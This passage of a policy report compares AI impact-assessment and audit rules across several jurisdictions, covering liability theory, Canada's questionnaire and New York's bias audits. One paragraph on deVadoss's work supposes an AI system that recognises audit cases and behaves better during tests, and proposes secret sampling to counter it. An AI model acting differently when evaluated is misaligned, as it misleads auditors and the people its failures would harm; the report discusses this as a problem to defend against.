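The maximum fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or about $20,000, which is a small sum for a large company. The government has also suspended fines for at least a year. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the suspension also covers fact-finding investigations, so the ministry may not discover many breaches until at least late January 2027. The ministry described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's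 *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

The South Korean government can argue that businesses needed time to learn a new law, and it has set up a support desk and published five guidelines. Its approach also has an advantage over the EU's postponement because the duties already apply. Conscientious companies have to start complying now, and the ministry can learn from their questions before it punishes anyone.

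### Brazil's bill and the Council of Europe's treaty

Brazil has no general AI law. The Senate approved Bill 2,338/2023 on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not passed it. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber's president had agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026. The vote did not take place, and by late August there was no new date.

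The AI bill passed by Brazil's Senate would regulate systems by risk level, based on their assessed impact on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). High-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact assessment, and its conclusions would be made public except for trade secrets. Companies would have to report serious incidents and could face fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. The Chamber of Deputies could still change any of these provisions.

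The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, among them the United States, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needs all three ratifications from member states.

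The convention would oblige governments to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to keep monitoring them. It would cover public authorities directly, but each party could choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so by implementing the AI Act, so ratification would require little or nothing new of European companies.

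In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method to help governments and companies assess AI systems. Assessors first look at the system's purpose, design and setting for signs of risk, and decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They consult the people whom the system may affect. They then judge each possible harm by its scale, the number of people it would reach, how reversible it is and its likelihood. Finally, they plan how to prevent or remedy the harms, and repeat the process as the system or its setting changes.

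The earlier example of ranking software that mistakes parental leave for unemployment shows why these questions are useful. Each applicant loses one chance of a job, which may not look very serious, but the same error affects everyone who took leave and becomes irreversible once the employer has filled the posts. An assessor who had thought about this might have told the retail chain to check the rankings before making offers. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require assessors to judge reversibility.

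### How the designs differ

The table compares seven sets of rules. The Colorado column covers the repealed 2024 act because its replacement relies mainly on notices and reviews rather than assessment. The Council of Europe's convention has no column because it would leave most of the points compared to each government.

| | EU | Canada (federal) | US federal agencies | Colorado (2024 act) | California | South Korea | Brazil (bill) |
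|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Listed use or regulated product | A department automates all or part of a decision | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Significant automated decisions and other risky uses of personal data | Significant effect in a listed area | High risk to life or rights |
| **Assessor** | Provider; notified body in some cases; some deployers assess rights | Department, with peer review from Level II | Agency, with an internal reviewer | Deployer | Business | Business | Developer or deployer |
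| **Approval needed** | Only where a notified body must certify | Yes, at Levels III and IV | An agency official accepts the risk | No | No | No | No |
| **Publication** | Entry in EU database | Assessment results | Inventory; summaries of waivers and exemptions | Summary on deployer's website | None | Notice to users | Conclusions of the assessment |
| **Reassessment** | Substantial modification | Change in functions or scope | Significant modification | Yearly, and after substantial modification | Material change, or three years | None set in the Act | Periodic |
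| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | None | None | 90 days, for discrimination | None | None for high-impact AI | Left to the regulator |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most duties | No fine | No fine; agency must stop the use | $20,000 per violation | About $8,000 per intentional violation | 30 million won | 50 million reais or 2% of turnover |
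| **Status, December 2026** | High-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | In force | In force | Repealed; replacement due January 2027 | Risk assessments in force; decision rules from January 2027 | In force; fines suspended | Awaiting a vote |

The triggers matter most for software that advises a person. Suppose recruiters use the ranking system but read every application and often overrule it. The system would be high-risk in the EU because of its purpose, and probably high-impact in South Korea because hiring is a listed area. Colorado's new act would probably cover it too, since a ranking can influence a decision without determining it. A US federal agency could argue that the system was not the principal basis for its choices, and a Californian business could argue that the system did not replace human judgement.

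Lawmakers who exempt such systems give organisations a reason to keep people involved, which may be good for applicants. But an organisation can satisfy the wording by giving a recruiter two minutes per file, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from careful review. The EU's test is easier to check because a provider's advertising and instructions are written evidence of what the system is for. However, it imposes the same duties on employers regardless of how much of the applications they read themselves.

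The regimes also assign duties to different parties. The EU and South Korea put most duties on the seller, who can correct the software once for all its customers. The US and Canadian governments put them on the agency that uses the system, which has to get information from the vendor through a contract. Vought's memo gives agencies a way to test a system from the outside, which partly reduces their dependence on the vendor. Colorado's 2024 act would have put duties on both the seller and the organization using the system, as the EU does to some extent, so that neither could assume the other had checked.

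Very few of these laws require a reviewer who is independent of the organisation that wants to use or sell the AI. M-25-21 comes closer than ordinary self-assessment because it requires written comments from someone at the agency who did not build the system. But that reviewer cannot stop the project, and OMB did not require agencies to publish the comments. Canada's peer review can bring in outside experts. Only the EU's notified bodies can refuse a private company's system before it goes on sale.

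Publication could partly replace outside review, as the federal inventories show. Because Homeland Security had published both versions of its list, journalists and researchers noticed that the precautions had disappeared. They could not have done this with California's assessments, which stay with the business, or with the EU's technical documentation. However, the inventories include only what agencies choose to enter. ICE had been using its translation tool for immigration interviews for about a year before the public list showed it as deployed.

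## Theory of what checks before and after deployment can achieve

A government can address unfair hiring software by requiring companies to check it before use or by letting rejected applicants sue afterwards. Economists compared these approaches long before AI, and their reasons for preferring checks before use apply much better to some AI uses than to others. More recently, theorists have studied whether firms legally required to assess a system do more than fill in forms, and how long an assessment remains informative.

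### When early rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that can favour either liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each approach costs to administer.

His earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the mathematics for all but the last. A firm spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) that it causes harm h. The best amount for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of the firm's assets. If victims sometimes don't sue, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay for only part of the harm, so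 it spends too little on precautions.

Regulation avoids this problem in the model, because firms must meet a standard before they operate. But the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard, suited to a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires $86.12 of precautions. Liability alone works better than this standard if firms own $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, but worse if firms own $60,000 and victims sue half the time. In the first case, using both and lowering the standard to $70 works better still, because the threat of lawsuits makes most firms do more than the minimum.

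Those who supply and use AI often know more about its risks than regulators do, which favours liability. The provider of the ranking system and the retail chain know far more than a ministry about the software and the people who apply for warehouse work. A regulator can know more when many users share a danger and each sees little of it. A hospital may notice one missed fracture, while an authority that receives reports from forty hospitals can notice that they all use the same scanner.

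The ability to pay damages matters most for small firms with many customers. A ten-person company can sell fracture-detection software to hundreds of hospitals, and one systematic error could injure more patients than the company could compensate. A large carmaker or retail chain can pay for much more of the harm it causes.

Victims are least likely to sue in hiring and lending. The victim of a crash with an automated car, by contrast, usually knows about the injury and whom to sue. Suppose an error in the system that ranks job applicants costs 400 of them €2,000 each in lost wages, or €800,000 in total, and would cost €50,000 to prevent. If one victim in 200 sues and wins, the company can expect to pay €4,000, so it saves money by leaving the error in. If one in ten sued and won, it would expect to pay €80,000, and prevention would be cheaper. A court could in theory multiply each award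 to make up for the missing claims, but a small company might then be unable to pay.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than checks before deployment, because courts act only after harm, while every provider of a listed system has to prepare documentation even if the system would never have hurt anyone. This advantage shrinks when one error affects thousands of people, since thousands of lawsuits may cost more than one early check.

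The case for early rules is therefore strongest where victims rarely discover the harm, as in hiring and lending, and where small firms could do great damage. EU law also gives victims limited help. Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require victims to prove fault, but they must still prove a defect, damage and causation. It does not cover the loss of a chance at a job.

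However, this reasoning assumes that firms must actually meet the standard before they operate. When a provider assesses its own system and an authority looks at the file only after a complaint, enforcement depends on someone noticing the harm, a weakness lawsuits share. The case for early rules would also look weaker if rejected applicants often sued successfully and vendors corrected their software in response, or if firms with a duty to assess took no more care than similar firms facing only lawsuits.

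### Why firms may comply only on paper

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst considered how companies would respond to a duty to assess. In his view, the duty should make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it, and produce documentation that helps regulators hold firms to account and make better policy. Only the developer knows the system well enough to write the assessment, so the law has to leave it some discretion and rely on its cooperation. But companies interpret the duty according to their own priorities, such as making a profit and avoiding liability.

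For example, an engineer at the software company might write that the ranking system probably underrates people who took time off to care for children. Those applicants could use that sentence in court, so the company's lawyer might replace it with a statement that the company has considered the needs of diverse groups. The company would still have an assessment to show, but a regulator would not learn about the problem from it. This complicates Shavell's case for combining rules with liability, because the fear of lawsuits that makes a firm more careful can also make its assessments less candid.

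Selbst expects early prevention to be difficult in the short term, but he is more optimistic about documentation, which can be useful even if firms don't comply fully. If fifty providers of hiring software submitted mediocre assessments and none had tested how it treated applicants with career breaks, a regulator would know what to ask for next. He also thinks the duty to carry out assessments could help gradually change developers' culture, which would reduce the need for enforcement.

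Thinking about problems early can still help a company that wants to avoid them. A question about career breaks is easy to address while engineers are choosing the training data, but addressing it after training may require a new model. Selbst suggests that regulators study how companies develop AI, including when teams pause and can readily report what they have done.

The hope that documentation will improve regulation depends on someone outside the company reading it. That hope would be hard to defend if regulators collected thousands of assessments over several years and never changed a rule or an inspection because of them. If firms regularly redesigned or abandoned systems because of their own assessments, Selbst would have been too pessimistic about preventing harm early.

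### Why more documentation need not mean more verification

Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of paper compliance. In the model, an AI vendor decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer sees both decisions, then chooses how closely to monitor the system. An authority can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence, which depends on how open the system is and how closely the customer monitors it.

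Openness costs the vendor money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor is only as open as the rules require. Customers monitor less when it would be hard to switch to another vendor. A retail chain that has built its recruitment around one system can't credibly threaten to leave, so it gains less from discovering faults. The authority then has less evidence, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm. The researchers call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

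In the model, the vendor lowers the probability of harm by

e = (λF / k) · (H + Δ),

up to the point where no harm remains. Here λF is the size of the expected penalty, k is the cost of reducing harm, and H is the pressure created by the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring. Δ is the pressure from independent audits. The vendor can limit H by being less open, but it has no such control over Δ.

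In the researchers' example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When switching is hard and nobody audits independently, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the effect of any real policy.

In the model, documentation can reduce harm if it makes faults easier to prove, which is what "openness" means here. If the required level of openness in the example doubles while switching stays hard, the probability of harm is about 25%, slightly lower than with easier switching. If the software company adds 200 pages about its internal committees but keeps its test data secret, it does not become more open in this sense. Burnat and Davidson therefore distinguish documents that the provider controls from tests that a regulator controls.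 Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, providers mainly produce documents that they control, whereas a notified body can run its own tests.

Outside audits can also become a formality, because the auditor and the company may both benefit from looking rigorous. Incident reports are another source of evidence, but they add little pressure on vendors if firms report few incidents or authorities do not follow up on them.

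The result depends on the assumption that authorities need evidence the vendor partly controls. The model has only one vendor, so it leaves out competition. If many vendors published their test data voluntarily to attract customers, its prediction that they stop at the legal minimum would be wrong. The model also predicts that independent access will make vendors spend more on reducing harm and narrow the gap between the performance they report and the performance outsiders measure. If neither happened after regulators gained such access, that would count against the model.

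### When an updated system is no longer the one that was assessed

Even a rigorous independent audit covers only the version the auditor saw. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds rules to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers make further changes. The software's accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a different one that needs a new assessment.

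Ferrario judges whether an updated AI system is still the same system by what it does rather than by its parts. It is the same if it has the same function, has to meet the same requirements on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets them to the same level. The provider of the triage software added requirements for fairness and explanations, so the updated software probably counts as a different system, unless the provider had planned those additions in the original assessment.

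The AI Act's rule on substantial modification follows similar reasoning but does not specify how to measure the level. Ferrario suggests combining the measurements into a few broad levels, so that a drop to a lower level leads to a new assessment but a small fluctuation does not. A temporary decline in one measurement could be acceptable if the others stayed high. This is practical, but a combined level can hide discrimination against a small group, just as an overall accuracy figure can. Setting a separate minimum for each group would reduce this risk.

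The Act allows providers to plan updates in advance, which could avoid some disputes. But Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI.

If the ranking system discriminates at the retail chain, an authority also has to decide whether the town council's copy, which has different settings and another product name, needs the same correction. Ferrario finds no criterion in the AI Act for deciding when two systems count as the same.

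Some updates need no new assessment but still cause problems for users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which users cannot explain why the same input now gives a different output. A recruiter may have learned over a year that a score below 40 usually means the applicant lacks a forklift licence. If a CV that scored below 40 scores 55 after an update, her experience may now mislead her, even if the new version is better overall. Notices about every change would overwhelm her, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes above a threshold of importance.

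These proposals require providers to describe a system's function and requirements precisely enough for others to test them. Ferrario's criteria would settle few disputes if trained assessors often disagreed about whether an update had created a new system. They would also be inadequate if two versions of a system matched on every measurement but harmed different people. Update opacity would matter less if experiments showed that users quickly adjust to unannounced changes.

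### Conformity as a failure rate with an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would include these limits in the result of the assessment. An assessor would not simply declare that a system conforms. The assessor would state that a particular version fails in less than, say, 5% of a specified mix of cases, with a given level of confidence and until a given date. If the date passed, the version changed or monitoring raised an alarm, the approval would lapse and a fallback such as human review would take over.

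The paper criticises the AI Act for specifying neither a confidence level nor an expiry date. The criticism about expiry is too broad, because certificates from notified bodies expire after at most four or five years, though a provider's own declaration has no such limit. Neither document has to state a failure rate.

Suppose the software company wants to know how often its system misreads a CV, for example by recording parental leave as unemployment. It checks 300 CVs drawn at random from real applications and finds no errors. If the system misread 1% of CVs, the chance of reading all 300 correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower if the error rate were higher. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore just under 1% (1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%). One error among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

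If 10,000 people applied in a quarter, an error rate just below 1% would still affect nearly 100 of them. The 95% confidence level means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%.

The bound holds only while the system and the kind of inputs it receives stay the same. If the company installs a new language model, it has no trials of the new version. If applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, the 300 old CVs no longer represent the ones the system receives. The trials must also be independent, and 300 CVs written on one agency's template might provide little more evidence than a single CV.

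The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 30 of the 300 CVs list a foreign diploma, the upper bound for that group is about 9.5%. To bring it down to 1%, the company would need 300 such CVs, which means a random sample of about 3,000. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a group that makes up 1% of cases has a failure rate of 15%, three times the limit. The system still passes a test of 400 cases 85% of the time, because it works well for everyone else.

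Repeated testing also raises the chance that a bad system passes. A system that misreads 1% of CVs has a 4.9% chance of passing each test, so a company that tested 14 equally bad versions would have about an even chance that at least one passed. The permitted error could be reduced with each test, but when deVadoss's simulations halved it every time, only 21% of acceptable versions passed.

A system might also recognise a test and behave better during it. A system that normally fails in 6% of cases, but 60% less often when it recognises a test, could pass a test with a 5% failure limit 74% of the time. deVadoss proposes choosing the test cases secretly from ordinary use, which reduces the chance of passing to 0.2%. The auditor would commit to the selection in advance and reveal it afterwards, so nobody could change it after seeing the results.

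The paper also shows why a falling number of incidents can be misleading. A hospital that switches off its software and returns to human review will report fewer AI failures, even if the review costs more than the failures it prevents.

The approach assumes that people can agree on what counts as a failure and that someone independent checks the cases. Agreement is a reasonable assumption for misread CVs but much harder to reach for the ranking itself, because recruiters disagree about who deserved an interview. A low failure rate also does not make discrimination lawful, so the method can support a judgement about people's rights but cannot replace it.

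deVadoss's evidence comes only from calculations and simulations, so the method still needs a trial on real systems. In such a trial, if systems already known to exceed the limit passed more often than the confidence level allows, the sampling or the assumption of independence would be wrong. The paper also proposes giving a real software agent clues about which cases are part of an audit. If the agent behaved no better on those cases, there would be less reason to keep the selection secret.

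## Evidence from published assessments and audits in Canada and New York

Where the law makes organisations publish their assessments, outsiders can check them. Canadian federal departments have had to assess new automated decision systems and publish the results since April 2020. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. People who looked for these documents found few, and in both places it is hard to tell how many should have been published.

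### Canada's directive and its questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal administration, and the secretariat is its staff.) The directive applies when a system makes, or helps an official make, a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing benefit applications, admitting people to Canada and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. A US agency can argue that AI was not the principal basis for a decision, but that argument would not exempt a Canadian department, because the directive also covers systems that only assist officials.

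The directive originally covered only services to people outside the government. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in April 2023 extended it to internal services, which include hiring federal employees.

A department finds out what it has to do by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire described earlier. The 65 risk questions cover six areas, which the Government of Canada weights unevenly. Questions about data are worth up to 55 of the 169 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52, but the type of decision is worth only 8. A system could therefore score the maximum for both impact and decision type, 60 points in all, and still be at Level II, "moderate impact", if it scored no more than 24 of the 109 points in the other areas. A simple program that uses little personal data but can cut off someone's income might score this way.

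The table shows the main safeguards required at each level in the April 2023 version of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| **Notice to the public** | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
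| **Explanation** | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal |
| **Final decision** | May be automated | May be automated | Human | Human |
| **Staff training** | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| **Approval to operate** | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

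The government amended the directive again in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes improved transparency, testing and monitoring, and made senior officials more accountable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out the proposals behind these changes. They would have required a public notice and an assistant deputy minister's approval even at Level I, but would still have required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

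### When good answers lower the level

To see what a change of level means in practice, suppose the system with 90 risk points in the earlier example decides claims for a disability benefit. The department gives it 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 26 for impact and 30 for data. The total puts it at Level III.

With 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the department gets the 15% deduction and the system drops to Level II. The program may then refuse a claim without a human making the final decision. The deputy head no longer has to approve the system, staff don't need to take a course, and the department can publish a shorter notice. Refused claimants still get an individual explanation, and one outside expert still reviews the system.

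The deduction makes this difference for systems with roughly 86 to 99 risk points. It also moves systems with 44 to 49 points from Level II to Level I, and those with about 128 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III, which removes the need for Treasury Board approval. It cannot lower a system by more than one level.

There are sensible reasons for such a rule. A department that checks its data for bias, keeps an audit trail and offers a workable appeal probably runs a safer system than one that does none of these things. The prospect of a lower level also gives departments a reason to add safeguards during design, when doing so is still cheap.

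But the deduction doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the system's actual risks. Good privacy protection earns points even if the main danger is that sick people wrongly lose their income. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still reach 62 through its other answers. Some answers may also describe intentions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a question on whether a department has mitigated bias or will do so. The second assessment before launch should reveal some measures that were promised but not carried out, though the same team may be answering.

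Peer review is the main outside check on these answers. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes questions on whether the documentation supports the responses and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. A careful reviewer could therefore move the disability system back to Level III. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that the department chooses the reviewer. Systems at Level I also need no review, so a department whose system has 45 risk points can use its mitigation answers to reach Level I and avoid the review that would have checked those answers.

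It would be safer to use the unreduced risk score to determine whether a human must make the final decision, and to apply the deduction to other duties only after a reviewer has confirmed the answers. Otherwise a claimant can lose a mandatory safeguard because the department reported some voluntary ones.

### How many assessments departments have published

The first assessments appeared slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also reported that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an assessment. This may not have been a breach, because the directive did not yet cover internal services.

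By 2022, the number had risen to five. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, suggested several reasons it was still low: the directive applied only to systems developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the rules. Possible consequences for non-compliance ranged from extra training to financial penalties for individual officials, but the secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

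Bitar and colleagues also found that the directive did not require departments to publish anything about the peer review and was unclear about when they had to publish an assessment, which made it hard to tell whether one was late. The 2023 amendments required departments to publish the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch.

In August 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported 22 published assessments, nearly half from the immigration department. It did not break them down by level. More have followed, including one for facial recognition in the passport programme, listed on the Open Government Portal as released in August 2025. Its record is tagged with a peer review and an analysis of effects on different groups, whereas the record for a 2021 assessment of the ArriveCAN travel app mentions neither.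 The difference fits the stricter publication rules, but two records are very little evidence.

The portal gives each record's release date, but its listing doesn't show when the system went into use. A reader has to find the launch date elsewhere to tell whether a department assessed a system too late. This is harder to judge for older systems, because existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

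The fourth review, in 2024, aimed to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the secretariat had not been verifying it systematically. It proposed that, before a system's launch, an assistant deputy minister send the secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that the secretariat publish an overview every year. The government's 2026 guidance refers to a reporting duty with the same number as this proposal, so the government probably adopted it. The review also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrule the system. These records could show whether human oversight changes any decisions, which an assessment written before launch cannot. Another proposal would have loosened the directive by ending the duty to release government-owned source code.

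### A register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Comparing the 409 systems with the 22 assessments is a poor measure of compliance with the directive, because the assessment count is more than a year older and the register covers much more than decisions about people. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, to make departments more efficient. Many of these, such as a program that summarises documents for staff, would need no assessment. The register also includes systems still in development, while the directive applies only once a system affects real people.

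Researchers could make a more useful comparison by checking each register entry, identifying the systems that help make decisions about people, and asking each department for the assessment. They would still miss some cases because the government compiled the register from existing sources, such as published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that no department had assessed and nobody had asked about could be missing from both the register and the portal.

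Das and colleagues examined how the register's entries describe the officials who use each system, the procedures around it and the uncertainty of its output. They concluded that the register describes technical capabilities but obscures the discretion and training that staff need, so that AI looks like a reliable tool rather than part of a decision someone might contest. They warned that the register could offer "visibility without contestability". Because they studied only the descriptions, their findings do not show that staff lack discretion or training. But the omission matters to someone who wants to know whether an official looked at their refused application. The impact assessments include questions about appeals and audit trails, so linking each register entry to its assessment would fill part of the gap.

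### The immigration department's work permit tool

One of the more informative assessments concerns a tool that the immigration department uses to sort work permit applications from young people in its International Experience Canada programme. The department published its analysis of the tool by gender and age along with the questionnaire results. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the assessment process, told Kaye that he was surprised to see the analysis. He and other lawyers had previously asked for such analyses, with little success.

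The analysis helped show that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. Before that, a lawyer whose client had waited months could only guess why. A lawyer who knows the factors can ask whether a 19-year-old applicant's limited travel history is relevant to eligibility or mostly reflects their age and lack of money.

Such an analysis can only find differences between the groups it compares. Suppose the tool sends 30% of both men and women to a slower manual review. A comparison by gender would find no difference, even if the tool sent 10% of applicants from one country and 60% from another. Some differences between countries may be lawful, since countries present different immigration risks, but a department has to measure them before anyone can discuss whether they are justified. A questionnaire score of 45% would not help much here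 on its own, because it does not measure which applicants wait longer.

The lawyers learned this from an accompanying document that the department had not usually published. For people affected by a system, a list of the factors it uses may be more useful than its impact level. Kaye's interviews suggest that the quality of assessments varies. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process at the secretariat, said they had improved over five years but were not all equal. Earlier ones often came from IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or human rights. Deshaies has an interest in describing the process as improving, but he was open about its weaknesses and, as a co-author of the third review, had reported the low number of assessments.

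### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 focuses on how a hiring tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity, a much narrower question than Canada's directive covers. The city council passed the law in 2021. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* recounts that the city postponed enforcement twice before starting on 5 July 2023.

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, the notice must state that the employer uses such a tool, list the qualifications the tool assesses, and describe the data the employer collects and how long it keeps them.

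The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, requiring that the tool's output be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions drawn from other factors. If the retail chain's recruiters read only the applications the software ranks highest, the law probably applies. If the chain says the score is one of five equally important considerations, it can conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to report that conclusion to the city.

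### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides this selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retail chain, and the tool selects 400 of the men and 280 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, meaning a woman was 70% as likely as a man to be selected. The ratio for men is 1.

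Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaching this law. A rejected applicant could still cite the figure in a discrimination case.

The ratio also does not measure how certain the result is. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied, and the tool had selected 20 of the men and 14 of the women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but a gap of six people could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 in each group and the same selection rates, the gap almost certainly did not arise by chance.

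Many tools score applicants rather than select them. For these tools, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss disparities among the top scorers, from whom employers choose. If 520 of the 1,000 men and 480 of the 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But if the chain interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7% and 3% and the ratio is 0.43. The chain would have followed the rules, but an audit of the scores would not reveal this disparity.

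The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. It doesn't check whether the tool chooses people who are good at the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have excellent impact ratios.

### Looking for the audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may use a tool that it considers exempt, or may have no such tool, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers chose their title to warn against concluding that more than 95% of the employers broke the law.

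The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, which nobody knows. If all of them did, fewer than 5% of those covered had published an audit. If only 36 did, half had published one. If only the 18 that published an audit used such tools, every employer had complied with that part of the law. This last possibility is hard to believe, given how common hiring software is among large employers, but the study's data don't rule it out.

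The audits that Wright and colleagues found mostly reported impact ratios above 0.80. These audits are probably a favourable selection, because an employer that gets a poor result can stop using the tool, or reconsider whether the law covers it, and then publish nothing. The high ratios are therefore weak evidence that hiring tools rarely discriminate by sex or race, especially tools that employers never had audited or whose audits they did not publish.

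*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) helps explain what happens before publication, drawing on interviews with auditors and other people working under the law. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counts as a legitimate independent auditor. Many companies had decided that the narrow definition exempted their tools. The interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and auditors have a commercial interest in wider coverage. But the account fits the students' results better than the explanation that hardly any employer uses automated screening.

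The few published documents also seem to be of limited use to applicants. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations involved in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. An applicant who found a table of impact ratios would learn how the tool had treated groups in the past, but not why it had rejected her.

The law may have had effects that a search for documents would miss. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers becoming more cautious about AI hiring tools. If an employer stops using software that discriminated, applicants benefit even though no audit appears, unless the employer switches to unaudited recruiters with the same prejudices.

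### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000, with further penalties for candidates who did not receive a notice. Fines of this size are enough to matter to a small employer if the city detects the violations.

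On 2 December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's independent auditor of public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the city had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases.

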